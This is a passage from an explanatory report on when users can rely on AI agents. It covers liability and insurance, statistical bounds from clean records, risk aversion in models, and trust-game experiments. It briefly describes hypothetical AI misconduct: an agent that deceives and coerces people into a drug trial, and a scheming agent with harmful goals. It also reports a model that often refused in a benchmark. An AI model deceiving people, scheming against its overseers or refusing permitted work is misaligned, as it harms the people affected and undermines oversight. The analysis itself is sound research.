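Option value also requires a chance to learn, as the OECD stresses in its account of cost–benefit analysis. If the firm can learn about the agent only by using it, it gains nothing by waiting and needs a revocable trial to find out. The trial is worth less if the firm might miss the defect. If it has only a 50% chance of noticing a defective agent in the first year, being able to withdraw is worth 4 instead of 8. Leaked files are easy to miss, for example, because the victim may not hear of the leak for years.

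Withdrawing an agent's autonomy does not undo its past actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots on this point. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, whereas an agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation, and an irreversible step early in a long task limits every later attempt to correct it. Withdrawal may also be hard, for example if the firm has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

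### When the responsible firm cannot pay

A user can count on compensation only if the firm that owes it can pay. Lawyers call a party *judgment proof* if it cannot pay the full amount a court finds it liable for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled how such a party behaves. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything he has.

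If a developer has $1 billion and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, the victims can recover at most a tenth of the loss from the developer, so *r* cannot exceed 0.1. That is barely better than no recourse. A power company that would gain $10 million from using the agent, and would be the only victim of a failure, could accept a failure rate of one in 1,001 with no recourse and one in 901 with a tenth of the loss covered.

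The developer also has poor incentives, because it expects to pay only $10 million of the $100 million in expected harm each year. It would therefore release a product that brought in $30 million. A safety measure that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developer only $5 million, so the developer would refuse the measure if it cost $8 million.

Shavell shows that the developer's choice depends on the liability rule. Those figures are for *strict liability*, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would count the $8 million measure as proper care, taking it removes the entire expected penalty of $10 million, so the developer takes it. But the victims of a careful developer then receive nothing.

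A developer in this position has little reason to insure itself, since nine tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward harm it would otherwise never have to pay for. A government can make insurance compulsory, so that the developer has to count the whole expected loss when it decides whether to release the agent. But Shavell finds that this works well only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is and adjust the premium to match. If the insurer can't, a fully insured developer in his model takes no care at all. That is a serious worry for AI, where an insurer would have to judge the quality of training and testing from outside.

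Another proposal, described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make AI firms jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay. Each firm's share would depend on its risk, calculated by a formula with inputs such as computing power and revenue from AI products. The pool could raise *r* a great deal for victims. It is less certain to make firms more careful, because those two inputs measure a firm's size, and spending more on safety would not lower either.

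Shavell also discusses criminal penalties, direct safety regulation, and liability for parent companies or others who can control the firm's conduct and have assets of their own. These measures can supply some of the missing incentive.

### What a clean record leaves open

When the possible loss is this large, a user needs to know that the failure rate is very low, and it takes many runs to establish that. Suppose an agent has completed *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives a bound of approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were any higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

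After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If a failure could cause a $10 million loss, that record is consistent with an expected loss as high as $30,000 a run. Laplace's rule, which gives a single best estimate, puts the expected loss at about $10,000 a run. If each run saves $50, the user would need about 600,000 clean runs, or more than 11,000 years at one run a week, to bring the upper bound down to her break-even point.

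The bound assumes that future runs resemble past ones, but users naturally begin with small stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's behavior at small stakes can be a misleading guide to its behavior at large ones. The study offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble at even odds, and raised the gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept a sure sum about 5% below the average at $10 and about 15% below it at $10 million. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap grew from roughly zero to 8%, while two smaller open-weight models hardly changed. The frontier models became more careful, which is safer than the reverse, but someone who tried one with $1,000 would still misjudge how it would manage her retirement savings.

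A thousand copies of one model can build up a long record in a day, but that record is weaker evidence than its length suggests because the copies share their flaws. If a new style of forged invoice would fool one copy, it would probably fool them all, and they can keep a perfect record until the first such invoice appears. Suppose 100 copies complete 1,000 runs without a failure over ten weeks, and the risk is that some week will bring a trick that defeats every copy. The record then contains only ten independent observations, one for each week, and cannot exclude a 26% chance of disaster in the next week.

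Shared flaws also make losses harder to compensate. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance per month of causing a $10 million loss. The average loss is $10 million a month whether they fail independently or together. If they fail independently, there will usually be at most a few failures a month, and a developer with $1 billion can pay for all of them. If they always fail together, they cause a $10 billion loss once every 1,000 months on average, and the developer can pay only a tenth of it. The expected uncompensated loss is close to zero in the first case and $9 million a month in the second.

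The translator's refund promise has the same weakness. An operator can easily repay her $2,000 if she is the only victim, but not if five million customers each lose $2,000 on the same afternoon. Her *r* is therefore high for ordinary mistakes and low for widespread ones, and an average based on ordinary mistakes would overstate it.

Copies of an agent are also poor at checking one another. If an agent misses 2% of forgeries and an independent reviewer misses 2% of those, only 0.04% get past both. If the reviewer is a copy that makes the same mistakes, 2% still get through. When copies all fail at the same time, users also can't learn from one another's failures, because none happens early enough to warn the rest.

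### Harm that money does not repair

Every loss discussed so far in this section could be valued in money, but the leaked contract showed that some harms remain no matter how much anyone pays. Death is the extreme case because no payment can compensate the victim, even if it supports the family.

A loss can be too large to compensate without being infinite. If it were infinite, neither an agent nor a human could ever justify dispatching an ambulance, because the drive carries a small risk of killing someone. People accept small risks of death for higher pay or a shorter journey, so they do weigh such harms against ordinary benefits. But they do this beforehand, when they can still refuse, whereas compensation comes after the harm, without their prior agreement.

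Third parties usually have no chance to agree to the risk. Suppose each batch of invoices saves the translator $50 but carries a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a document, which would cost a client $100,000. The client would never discover the source, so he bears the whole expected loss of $100 per batch. If the translator counts only her own gains and losses, she has reason to go ahead, although the two of them together would be better off if she didn't.

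Adding the client's loss to the translator's gives the right answer in this case, but it leaves a moral difficulty about who bears the risk. If the chance of a leak were one in 4,000, his expected loss would be $25, and the combined sum would favour using the agent, even though she would get the whole benefit while he bore the risk. She could reply that he imposes similar risks on other people with his own agents, and that everyone gains from the practice. This is a reasonable defence of driving on a public road, but it is weaker here if he uses no agents or if hers is far riskier than most. She could also ask his permission, since he is her client, but she cannot ask a stranger whose details happen to be in her files.

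Strict liability lets injured strangers claim damages even when nobody was careless. It applies to activities that are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a person struck by rubble from a dynamite blast and one whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger. Weil would treat the development of frontier AI in much the same way. This seems fairer to bystanders than a negligence rule, but Shavell found that negligence can give a firm more reason to be careful when it has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause.

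Third parties also show the limits of defining trust as reliance without recourse. The client wasn't relying on the agent, so by this definition he wasn't trusting it, however much he stood to lose. The definition covers only the user's own exposure. A user may have good reason to trust an agent with her own money but no right to expose someone else's secrets to it.

### Limiting the loss in advance

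If nobody can repair or compensate for a loss afterwards, the remaining option is to keep it small, for example by granting autonomy in stages. In the two-year example, suppose the chance that the agent is sound is only 50%. Granting full autonomy at once loses the firm 30 on average, even if it can withdraw after a year. If the firm starts at a tenth of the scale, it risks 8 instead of 80 in the first year and can expand to full scale in the second if all goes well. This staged plan gains 0.5 × (1 + 10) − 0.5 × 8 = 1.5 on average.

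Granting autonomy in stages works only if the small trial exposes the defect. A forger may ignore an account that can pay out at most $100 and attack once the limit rises. Later stages therefore need their own limits.

A fixed cap on exposure helps even when the record is short. After 1,000 clean runs, capping each run's loss at $10,000 lowers the upper bound on the expected loss per run from $30,000 to $30, less than the $50 the run saves. The cap has to cover all the copies together, because with separate caps, 1,000 copies that fail at once could still lose $10 million. Caps work better for money than for information, because the translator cannot limit how far a confidential contract spreads once someone outside has it.

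A user can also set limits by type of action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts an agent's proposed actions into five classes of reversibility, from R0 to R4. By default, a gate requires approval for any action in the top three classes, while the user's existing rules still apply to the other two. The classes record what someone has declared about recovery, and the software does not provide the backups that recovery may depend on. An action can also do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so the paper keeps severity as a separate test.

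A *posted bond* is a sum that a firm deposits in advance and forfeits if its agent does harm. It addresses the risk that the firm will have no money when a claim arrives, so it would be useful against a small operator that might otherwise spend its assets or close down. It cannot enable a developer worth $1 billion to cover a $10 billion loss.

Bonds also resemble minimum asset requirements, which can shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who could afford the expected harm and might have been fairly careful.

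### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that courts should make developers pay in advance for disasters that would bankrupt them or leave nobody to sue them. When a smaller accident reveals the danger, courts would order the developer to pay *punitive damages* on top of compensation for the actual harm.

His follow-up post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, imagines an agent that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The episode is a near miss because an agent willing to do this might have done something far worse. Weil would give each plaintiff punitive damages of

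*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>).

*N* is the expected harm that no one could have compensated, estimated as of when the developer trained or deployed the system. *C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub> is the plaintiff's share of all the harm that courts can compensate. In the last fraction, *E*<sub>P</sub> is how much the precautions that would have protected this plaintiff would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of that effect across all compensable harms.

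The $1 billion developer could not pay $9 billion of a $10 billion loss. The chance of that loss is 1%, so *N* is $90 million. If the trial did $10 million of harm and one patient suffered $1 million of it, she would receive $1 million in compensation and $9 million in punitive damages. If the precautions that would have protected her were twice as effective as average against the larger risk, the punitive award would be $18 million. The developer can pay these sums, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to reduce a risk it could otherwise ignore.

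The last fraction is there because a firm might otherwise train its agents out of small, embarrassing failures and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged, a danger Weil acknowledges. He also concedes, in reply to a comment, that the scheme would not work well if developers expected near misses to be rare, because there would be few cases in which to charge them.

*N* is very hard to estimate. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause a catastrophe by each route and how likely it would be to do so, then adding up the results to get a lower bound. Juries would choose a figure from the range that experts thought reasonable. Current American law is another obstacle because it reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and has no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks such damages are more likely to come through legislation.

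The judgment-proof problem returns for the worst risks. Weil gives the example of a system that created a one in a million chance of human extinction. If we value eight billion lives at $10 million each, *N* comes to $80 billion, and the $1 billion developer could pay only an eightieth of it. Weil therefore pairs punitive damages with compulsory insurance that scales with a system's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer would have to convince an insurer before going ahead. He still presents the two together, according to a notice for his February talk (Harvard College, 2026). The insurance requirement may matter more than the damages, because it takes effect before anything goes wrong and does not depend on a near miss.

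### How cautious should the agent be?

An agent often has to choose under uncertainty, for instance whether to pay a doubtful invoice or ask first, and developers can influence how it chooses. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes that most people are somewhat averse to risk, which suggests that agents acting for them should be too, but questions whether the matter is that simple. If an agent is a stand-in for its user, it should copy her attitude to risk, even if she is unusually bold. If it is a tool, the developer can set its attitude within sensible limits and let her choose among versions. The second approach seems better wherever third parties are at risk, because a user's boldness doesn't justify endangering other people's interests, such as the secrets of a translator's client.

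Some developers' guidelines ask for special caution about irreversible harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Claude's Constitution* that humanity can afford some errors in the transition to powerful AI but must avoid irrecoverable ones. A specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from such documents, goes further. It tells a model facing possibly irreversible consequences to accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance, on the ground that missed opportunities usually recur. Option value explains part of this caution, since asking before an irreversible payment may have the better expected outcome once the agent counts what it could learn from the answer. But the specification would have the agent hold back even when asking has the worse expected outcome, which is a sensible safety margin if the agent's estimates of danger are unreliable.

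Current models differ widely in how they handle risk. Mikaelson and colleagues report that newer models tend to choose the option with the highest expected value, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so almost regardless of whether the scenario involved legal or moral constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused. Some models also took more care with other people's stakes. In place of a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Kimi K3 would accept as little as 9.6 tokens for certain when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. These results provide little direct evidence about catastrophes. The gambles all had even odds, whereas the worst harms are improbable, and Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what an agent does with real tools.

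Another line of research would make agents cautious about their own resources, to protect people if an agent turned out to have harmful goals. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that people could pay a cautious agent with harmful goals to cooperate. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, in which an agent values wealth *x* at −e^(−α*x*). The larger α is, the more strongly the agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble.

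*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses α = 0.01 per dollar. An agent with that level of risk aversion values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. Because the value it places on money approaches a limit as the sum grows, it would also take a sure $11 over a 10% chance of any sum, however large, with nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral agent would want more than $1 billion to give up a 10% chance of seizing $10 billion.

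The same attitude would be disastrous if the agent applied it to its user's money. It would refuse to process a batch that would save the translator $50 but might lose her $2,000, unless the chance of failure was below about one in a billion. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models on written descriptions of a risk-averse character. In the two Gemma models, where the training worked best, the caution carried over only weakly to money for another user, which is reassuring. But the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the intended degree of caution, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward.

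A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that risk aversion might make a scheming agent wary of doing anything unusual, including accepting a deal. The commenter also suspects that developers would retrain a model that took such deals until it stopped taking them, and that this retraining could select for worse motives.

### The cost of refusing

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control. They oppose building agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, and prefer agents that leave people some control. Their evidence is a review of products and published claims, sorted by the values at stake, so it identifies kinds of risk but doesn't measure how often harm occurs. Their position fits the case against irrevocable grants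 of autonomy, because an agent able to override human control could prevent anyone from withdrawing its access.

But the risk has to be weighed against the benefits, some of which also grow with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of helping a blind person through a busy staircase, which would hardly work if she had to approve every step. In the two-year example, refusing a revocable grant gives up an expected 10. Refusing an agent can also increase the expected loss, for example if the translator falls for 3% of forgeries when she pays invoices herself late at night and the agent falls for 2%.

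Refusing to delegate a task to an agent can also cause irreversible harm. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting because land left undeveloped this year can still be developed next year. But a patient whose scan waits weeks for a human reader may lose the chance of early treatment. In such cases, a hospital has to compare the harm an agent might do with the harm of delay, and neither has an adequate remedy.

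## Experiments on trust with and without recourse

The rational-choice model predicts that people will hand over more when they have more recourse, and that they will care only about the odds and the sums at stake, regardless of who or what decides the outcome. Economists have tested both predictions in games played for real money. In the older experiments, the trustee is another person. Newer experiments use AI systems, but they have mostly varied who keeps control and who takes the blame, and have rarely examined who pays.

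### The trust game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the game that most later experiments adapt. Two strangers in separate rooms start with $10 each. The first player can send any part of her $10 to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The second player can then return as much as he likes, or nothing. They play once, and neither the other player nor the experimenters can tell who made which choice.

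The design excludes reputation, contracts and punishment, and nobody refunds a first player who gets nothing back. Her recovery share *r* is therefore zero, and the amount she sends is the amount she trusts a stranger with, where trust means reliance without recourse. If both players cared only about money, she would send nothing.

EconPort's summary of the results, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reports that 30 of the 32 first players sent money. They sent $5.16 on average, and five sent the full $10. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. First players lost about 50 cents on average.

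Under Coleman's condition, the first player should send money only if she is confident enough in her partner. If an honest partner splits the tripled money evenly, she gains 50 cents on each dollar sent, and if he keeps everything she loses the dollar, so she needs to be 67% sure of him. Only 43% of those 28 partners returned more than they had been trusted with. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that first players also lose money on average in many later studies. If they were only investing, they would be repeating the same bad investment, so some of what they send is probably a gift.

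Berg and colleagues then showed a report of these results to 28 new pairs. The model predicts that first players would send less, since the report described a losing bet. They sent slightly more, $5.36 on average, and second players returned $6.46, turning the average loss into a gain of $1.10. The rise in repayments was only weakly significant. According to EconPort, first players may have been optimistic because the report showed a profit for people who had sent exactly $5 or $10.

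### Contracts of different strengths

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, gave the first player some recourse and varied its strength. She could offer the second player a contract or decline. If she declined, each got 50 cents. If she offered the contract and he honoured it, each got $1.50. If he breached it, someone drew a card to decide whether it would be enforced. If it was, she got $1.50 and he got $1.20; if not, she got 20 cents and he got $2.50.

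The chance of enforcement was 10%, 50% or 90%, and the players knew it. At 10% or 50%, a second player who cares only about money does better by breaching. At 50%, though, the first player has enough recourse that she doesn't need to trust him. Even if she is certain he will breach, she should make the offer, because she can expect 85 cents from it and only 50 cents from declining.

The experiment used 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard, who played nine rounds in six sessions. In five of the sessions they changed partners every round. Over the first three rounds of those five sessions, the results were:

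| Chance of enforcement | Prediction if both players care only about money | Contracts offered | Offers honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No offer | 51% | 51% |
| 50% | Offer, then breach | 93% | 32% |
| 90% | Offer, then performance | 100% | 86% |

The model predicts the first players' offers well, and these rise with recourse. It predicts the second players' behaviour less well. When enforcement was weakest, half of them honoured a contract they could have profited from breaking.

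Bohnet and colleagues expected the low figure in the middle row. In their theory, someone who can't rely on the law chooses her partners carefully, so honest people get more contracts and honesty spreads. With moderate enforcement she will deal with anyone, and dishonest people earn more than honest ones. The researchers call this the "crowding out" of trustworthiness. But the table is weak evidence for it, because the results differed between the two universities. At Harvard, second players honoured 61% of offers under 10% enforcement and 43% under 50%. At Berkeley they honoured a larger share under 50% than under 10%, although the 10% figure is based on only eight offers.

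Better evidence comes from the later rounds. After the third round, enforcement fell to 10% in every session and stayed there. The share of offers that second players honoured then rose from 41% to 77% over six rounds, and groups with a longer history of weak enforcement honoured more. A model in which people's motives never change does not predict this. However, the experiment did not test the proposed mechanism directly. The theory assumes that a first player can recognize an honest partner, but in the laboratory she knew only how many offers the group had made and honoured in the previous round.

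The paper's title also overstates what weak enforcement achieved. It eventually produced more honest partners, but so many first players stayed out that at most 41% of the possible contracts were both offered and honoured in any of those six rounds, compared with 86% under strong enforcement.

If the crowding theory is right, the operator's refund promise in the translator's case has a drawback. A customer who gets her money back after most failures has less reason to find out which agent is most reliable, so a developer that invests in reliability gains fewer customers by doing so.

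In the remaining session, eight pairs kept the same partners throughout. They cooperated in most rounds, and all eight pairs cooperated in the eighth. In the ninth and last round, no first player made an offer. The model predicts this collapse, as it did for the bookkeeper in his last month.

### When a contract is withdrawn

Recourse can also affect trust after the recourse is removed. Magee (2003), in *Doing Away with Lawyers*, describes an experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan. The first player had $8, which she could keep or pass on. If she passed it on, it tripled to $24, and the second player could either split it evenly or keep $20 and leave her with $4. She stood to gain $4 or lose $4, so Coleman's condition requires her to be at least 50% sure that he would split the money evenly.

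The pairs played four rounds. Some first players heard that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and all of them passed the money on. After two rounds, they heard that their partner had rejected the contract, and only about 40% of them passed the money on. Among players who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money on at the start, and this share did not fall in the third round.

The model predicts part of this result. Two good rounds under a contract are little evidence of a partner's honesty, since he had no real choice, and Malhotra and Murnighan argue that contracts keep people from seeing cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness. A first player in the third round would then trust her partner as much as a beginner without a contract would. The players in the experiment trusted their partners far less than that.

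The partner's refusal may explain the rest. Suppose she initially thinks he is 70% likely to be honest, and that an honest person would turn down a contract 20% of the time and a dishonest one 80% of the time. Once he turns it down, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to 37%, and she should keep her $8.

The sessions run by Bohnet and colleagues offer a rough check, because the experimenters cut the enforcement themselves, so the cut gave players no warning about each other. In the session that started with 90% enforcement, nine of the 14 first players still made an offer in the next round, a larger share than the 13 of 27 in the sessions that had 10% enforcement from the beginning. In the sessions that started at 50%, only seven of 28 made an offer, but those players had just watched most of their group's contracts being broken. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people react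 less to losing a remedy than to what they infer about the other side from its loss. An operator that drops its refund promise after a few months should therefore expect customers to trust it less than if it had never made one, unless it can give an innocent reason.

### Betrayal aversion

In the last round of the contract game, 35 of the 69 first players with changing partners refused to make an offer. Under the model this was a mistake, because with 10% enforcement an offer is profitable on average if at least 15% of second players are honest. The experimenters had just announced the results of the eighth round, in which second players had honoured at least 40% of the offers in each of these sessions.

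Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, give a possible reason. They asked people to choose between a certain $10 and a risk that would pay either $15 or $8. Under Coleman's condition, a person should take the risk if the chance of $15 is above 28.6%. Each participant named the lowest chance of $15 she would accept, without knowing the true chance. She took the risk only if the true chance was at least that high, so naming a false figure could only hurt her.

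The 145 participants, all students, each faced one of three versions. In the trust game, played by 31 pairs, the second person chose the outcome and earned more by choosing the one that was bad for the first. In a lottery, 25 people faced the same sums, but chance decided the outcome. In the third version, played by 29 pairs, chance also decided, but a second person received the same payments as in the trust game. This let Bohnet and Zeckhauser separate betrayal from feelings about another person's earnings.

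On average, people demanded a 54% chance when a person decided, 37% in the plain lottery, and 32% in the lottery with a second person present. The true figure was 29%, the share of second players who turned out to be trustworthy.

The model doesn't predict this gap, because the money was the same in all three versions. It can account for the gap if the loss includes how bad betrayal feels as well as the money. Someone who doesn't mind risk and demands 54% from a stranger values the $8 she gets after a betrayal at about $4.10, while someone who demands 32% when chance decides the outcome values the $8 at about $7.60. On these averages, being betrayed by a stranger feels as bad as losing another $3.50, which is more than the $2 actually at stake.

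Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that their data fit explanations other than an aversion to betrayal. In particular, people may dislike handing control to someone else, whether or not that person betrays them. To support the betrayal explanation, Bohnet and Zeckhauser cite experiments in which employers paid to punish employees who had taken a high wage and then shirked, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

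A refund does not remove the betrayal cost. Suppose someone promised to repay the $2, so that the bad outcome paid $10 like the safe choice. Under the original model, a person should then take the risk at any odds, since there is nothing to lose. With a betrayal cost of $3.50 that money doesn't reduce, the average person would still demand about a 41% chance of the good outcome. In Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, Bohnet draws the same conclusion about damages under American contract law.

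### Does compensation increase trust?

Some experiments have varied compensation directly, and their results differ by country. *The Elasticity of Trust* (Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues, 2012) compared the United States with Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, using a trust game in which the researchers could raise the payment to a betrayed first player. Its conclusion, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of trust in the Middle East* (2011), was that making betrayal less costly increased trust in the United States but not in Jordan. In Saudi Arabia, people trusted more when they could pay to take revenge.

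In *The Elasticity of Trust*, Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser asked people in five countries for the lowest odds at which they would trust someone. Willingness to trust responded more to the cost and likelihood of betrayal in Switzerland and the United States than in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Men accounted for more of the difference than women did.

The model predicts the American result but not the Jordanian one. Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people in the Gulf and Jordan mostly deal within families and groups that prevent betrayal, so they expect near-certain loyalty and refuse anything less. Americans often deal with strangers under contracts that provide for damages, and they are used to treating a breach as a cost. This explanation is broad and groups together countries that differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that a refund promise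 will affect every user of an AI agent equally.

They also point out that compensation can make a human trustee less honest. A second player who dislikes unequal outcomes may hold back from taking the money because that would leave his partner much worse off than him. If she gets compensation, betraying her creates a smaller gap, so he has less reason to hold back. A higher *r* can therefore lower *q*, even when the trustee pays nothing either way.

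### Handing decisions to an AI

It is unclear whether people would require the same odds to rely on an AI agent as they demand from a person, or those they accept from a lottery. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* reports no experiment, but it sets out a theory on which the answer depends on how much the system seems to think and choose for itself. According to the theory, people look to the designer when the system seems like a mere tool, but its failures feel more like betrayals when it seems to have a mind of its own. Giving an agent a name and a voice may therefore make users more reluctant to rely on it.

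Researchers have put AI systems in the second player's role in the trust game, but the results are hard to interpret. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, note that an AI system is unlikely to value money as people do, so it may have no temptation to resist. A first player who sends it $5 may just be guessing how someone programmed it.

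Economists have learned more from experiments in which people can delegate useful work. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, a pattern now known as *algorithm aversion*. In 2018 they found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveys economists' experiments since 2020 and finds no general tendency to avoid or prefer algorithms. Depending on the setting, people may ignore good systems or follow bad ones.

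Some findings fit the model closely. Chevrier and colleagues found that people choosing which forecaster to delegate to relied mainly on expected payoffs and cared less about how often or how badly each one erred. Germann and Merkle found that investors cared more about returns than about whether a human or an algorithm produced them. But they were slow to move to the better performer because they had trouble telling skill from luck, which is hard to do from a short track record.

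Other findings go against the threshold rule. The rule depends on people noticing the difference between, say, 95% and 98% reliability, but Diecidue and colleagues (2026) found that people respond too little to changes in the probability that a machine's prediction is right. In another experiment by Chevrier and colleagues, people were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human, and they earned less as a result.

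### The option to override

Later work suggests that the 2018 result about adjustable algorithms largely reflects people's wish for control rather than their attitude to machines. Ivanova-Stenzel (2025), as Irlenbusch reports, found that people underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents demonstrably outperformed them. In an earlier experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, feedback on performance made people rely on AI more but rarely removed their wish to stay in control.

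These findings also bear on betrayal aversion. If people hesitate to delegate even to software, which has no goodwill to withdraw, then some of the extra odds that Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants demanded may have reflected reluctance to give up control. The model has no term for this reluctance. One could add it as a fixed penalty for delegating, but no refund would reduce it.

Overriding an AI sometimes improves the outcome and sometimes worsens it. In a field experiment on loan applications by Wang and colleagues (2026), people improved on an algorithm when they had enough information to question its bad recommendations. Awuah and colleagues (2026) studied teacher screening in Ghana and found that full automation did better than AI assistance, because the human evaluators ignored the AI and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading. Kim and colleagues found that managers overrode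 algorithms to serve other aims, such as their own prior beliefs, which lost some of the gain in accuracy.

These results show that the simple model of approval is incomplete, because it includes the failures a user catches but not the correct decisions she wrongly overrides. Suppose the translator's agent handles 98% of invoices correctly. She reviews them all, catches 80% of the errors, and wrongly blocks 3% of the correct payments. The error rate rises from 2% to about 3.3%. Wrongly blocking a payment usually costs less than paying a forger, so the review may still be worth doing, but it helps less than the 80% catch rate suggests.

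Choosing what to review is hard too. Fügener and colleagues found that people and AI together could outperform the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to pass to a human. People struggled to choose which cases to pass to the AI because they could not tell which tasks were difficult for them. A user who reviews only the actions that look risky to her faces a similar problem.

Still, a right to override may keep people using a system that helps them. Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that automated investment advice worked best when investors were free to ignore it, because this freedom kept them engaged.

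### Who takes the blame

No experiment in Irlenbusch's survey varies the compensation a user can expect when an AI system fails, and he lists liability rules among the subjects economists should study next. Several experiments do examine recourse against the user, in the form of sanctions she may face when her agent harms someone else.

Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which participants' moral choices affected real donations. Participants delegated these choices to an AI more often than to another person, and Irlenbusch attributes this to the chance to shift responsibility. Participants may be right to expect less blame when they delegate to an AI. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues, people who had delegated a task were treated more leniently after a bad result if they had delegated it to a machine rather than a human.

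Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to ask an AI to act dishonestly when they could do so indirectly, by setting it a goal or giving it examples to learn from, because this left their intent unclear.

Users are more cautious when the blame stays with them. Allen and Choudhury found that experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm's advice than other workers because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice.

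The model predicts both patterns if the user's loss *L* includes the blame she expects. She delegates more when the blame will fall elsewhere and less when it will fall on her. This is bad for third parties, because the leniency that encourages the translator to delegate also reduces her client's recourse. A rule that held her as responsible for her agent's actions as for her own would remove the incentive. It might also make her refuse an agent that is better than she is, as the experienced workers did.

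### Small stakes and reversible losses

The sums in these games are small. A first player in the contract game risked 30 cents a round, and even a betrayed player in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game left with $18, including $10 for turning up. People may be more generous or less careful with money an experimenter has just given them than with their savings. A betrayal cost larger than a $2 loss is also not necessarily larger than a $2,000 loss. If it stays near $3.50, the model needs no correction for it at the translator's scale.

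Players in most of the games also knew each payoff exactly, and in the contract game they knew the chance of enforcement too. A user would have to guess these, and rarely knows how often an operator honours its refund promise. A single choice, or even nine rounds in 45 minutes, gives people little time to grow careless about checking.

Many of the AI experiments concern advice, which a user can ignore, rather than actions. The delegation experiments come closer to agent autonomy, but they usually involve one bounded decision rather than weeks of access to someone's accounts. Field experiments such as the one in Ghana have realistic stakes, but Irlenbusch warns that their results may depend on the organization, task and population.

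For ethical reasons, hardly any of these experiments involve a loss that nobody can undo. Research on privacy is a partial exception, since people who sell personal data may never get it back. Friehe and colleagues (2025) found that people became less willing to sell their data once they realized that the sale would compromise other people's privacy. They were more considerate than the user in the model, who counts only her own losses. But in experiments by Klockmann and colleagues on data used to train an AI, people who thought their own contribution too small to matter ignored the harm it would do to those who came after them.

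## How much autonomy users grant in practice

People who use AI agents at work risk their own files and accounts for months, and the companies that sell the agents keep records of what happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most relevant source for this report's model of trust because it covers approval, interruption and reversibility.

The study has two data sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so it can't follow an agent through a whole task. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, though nearly all of them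 involve software.

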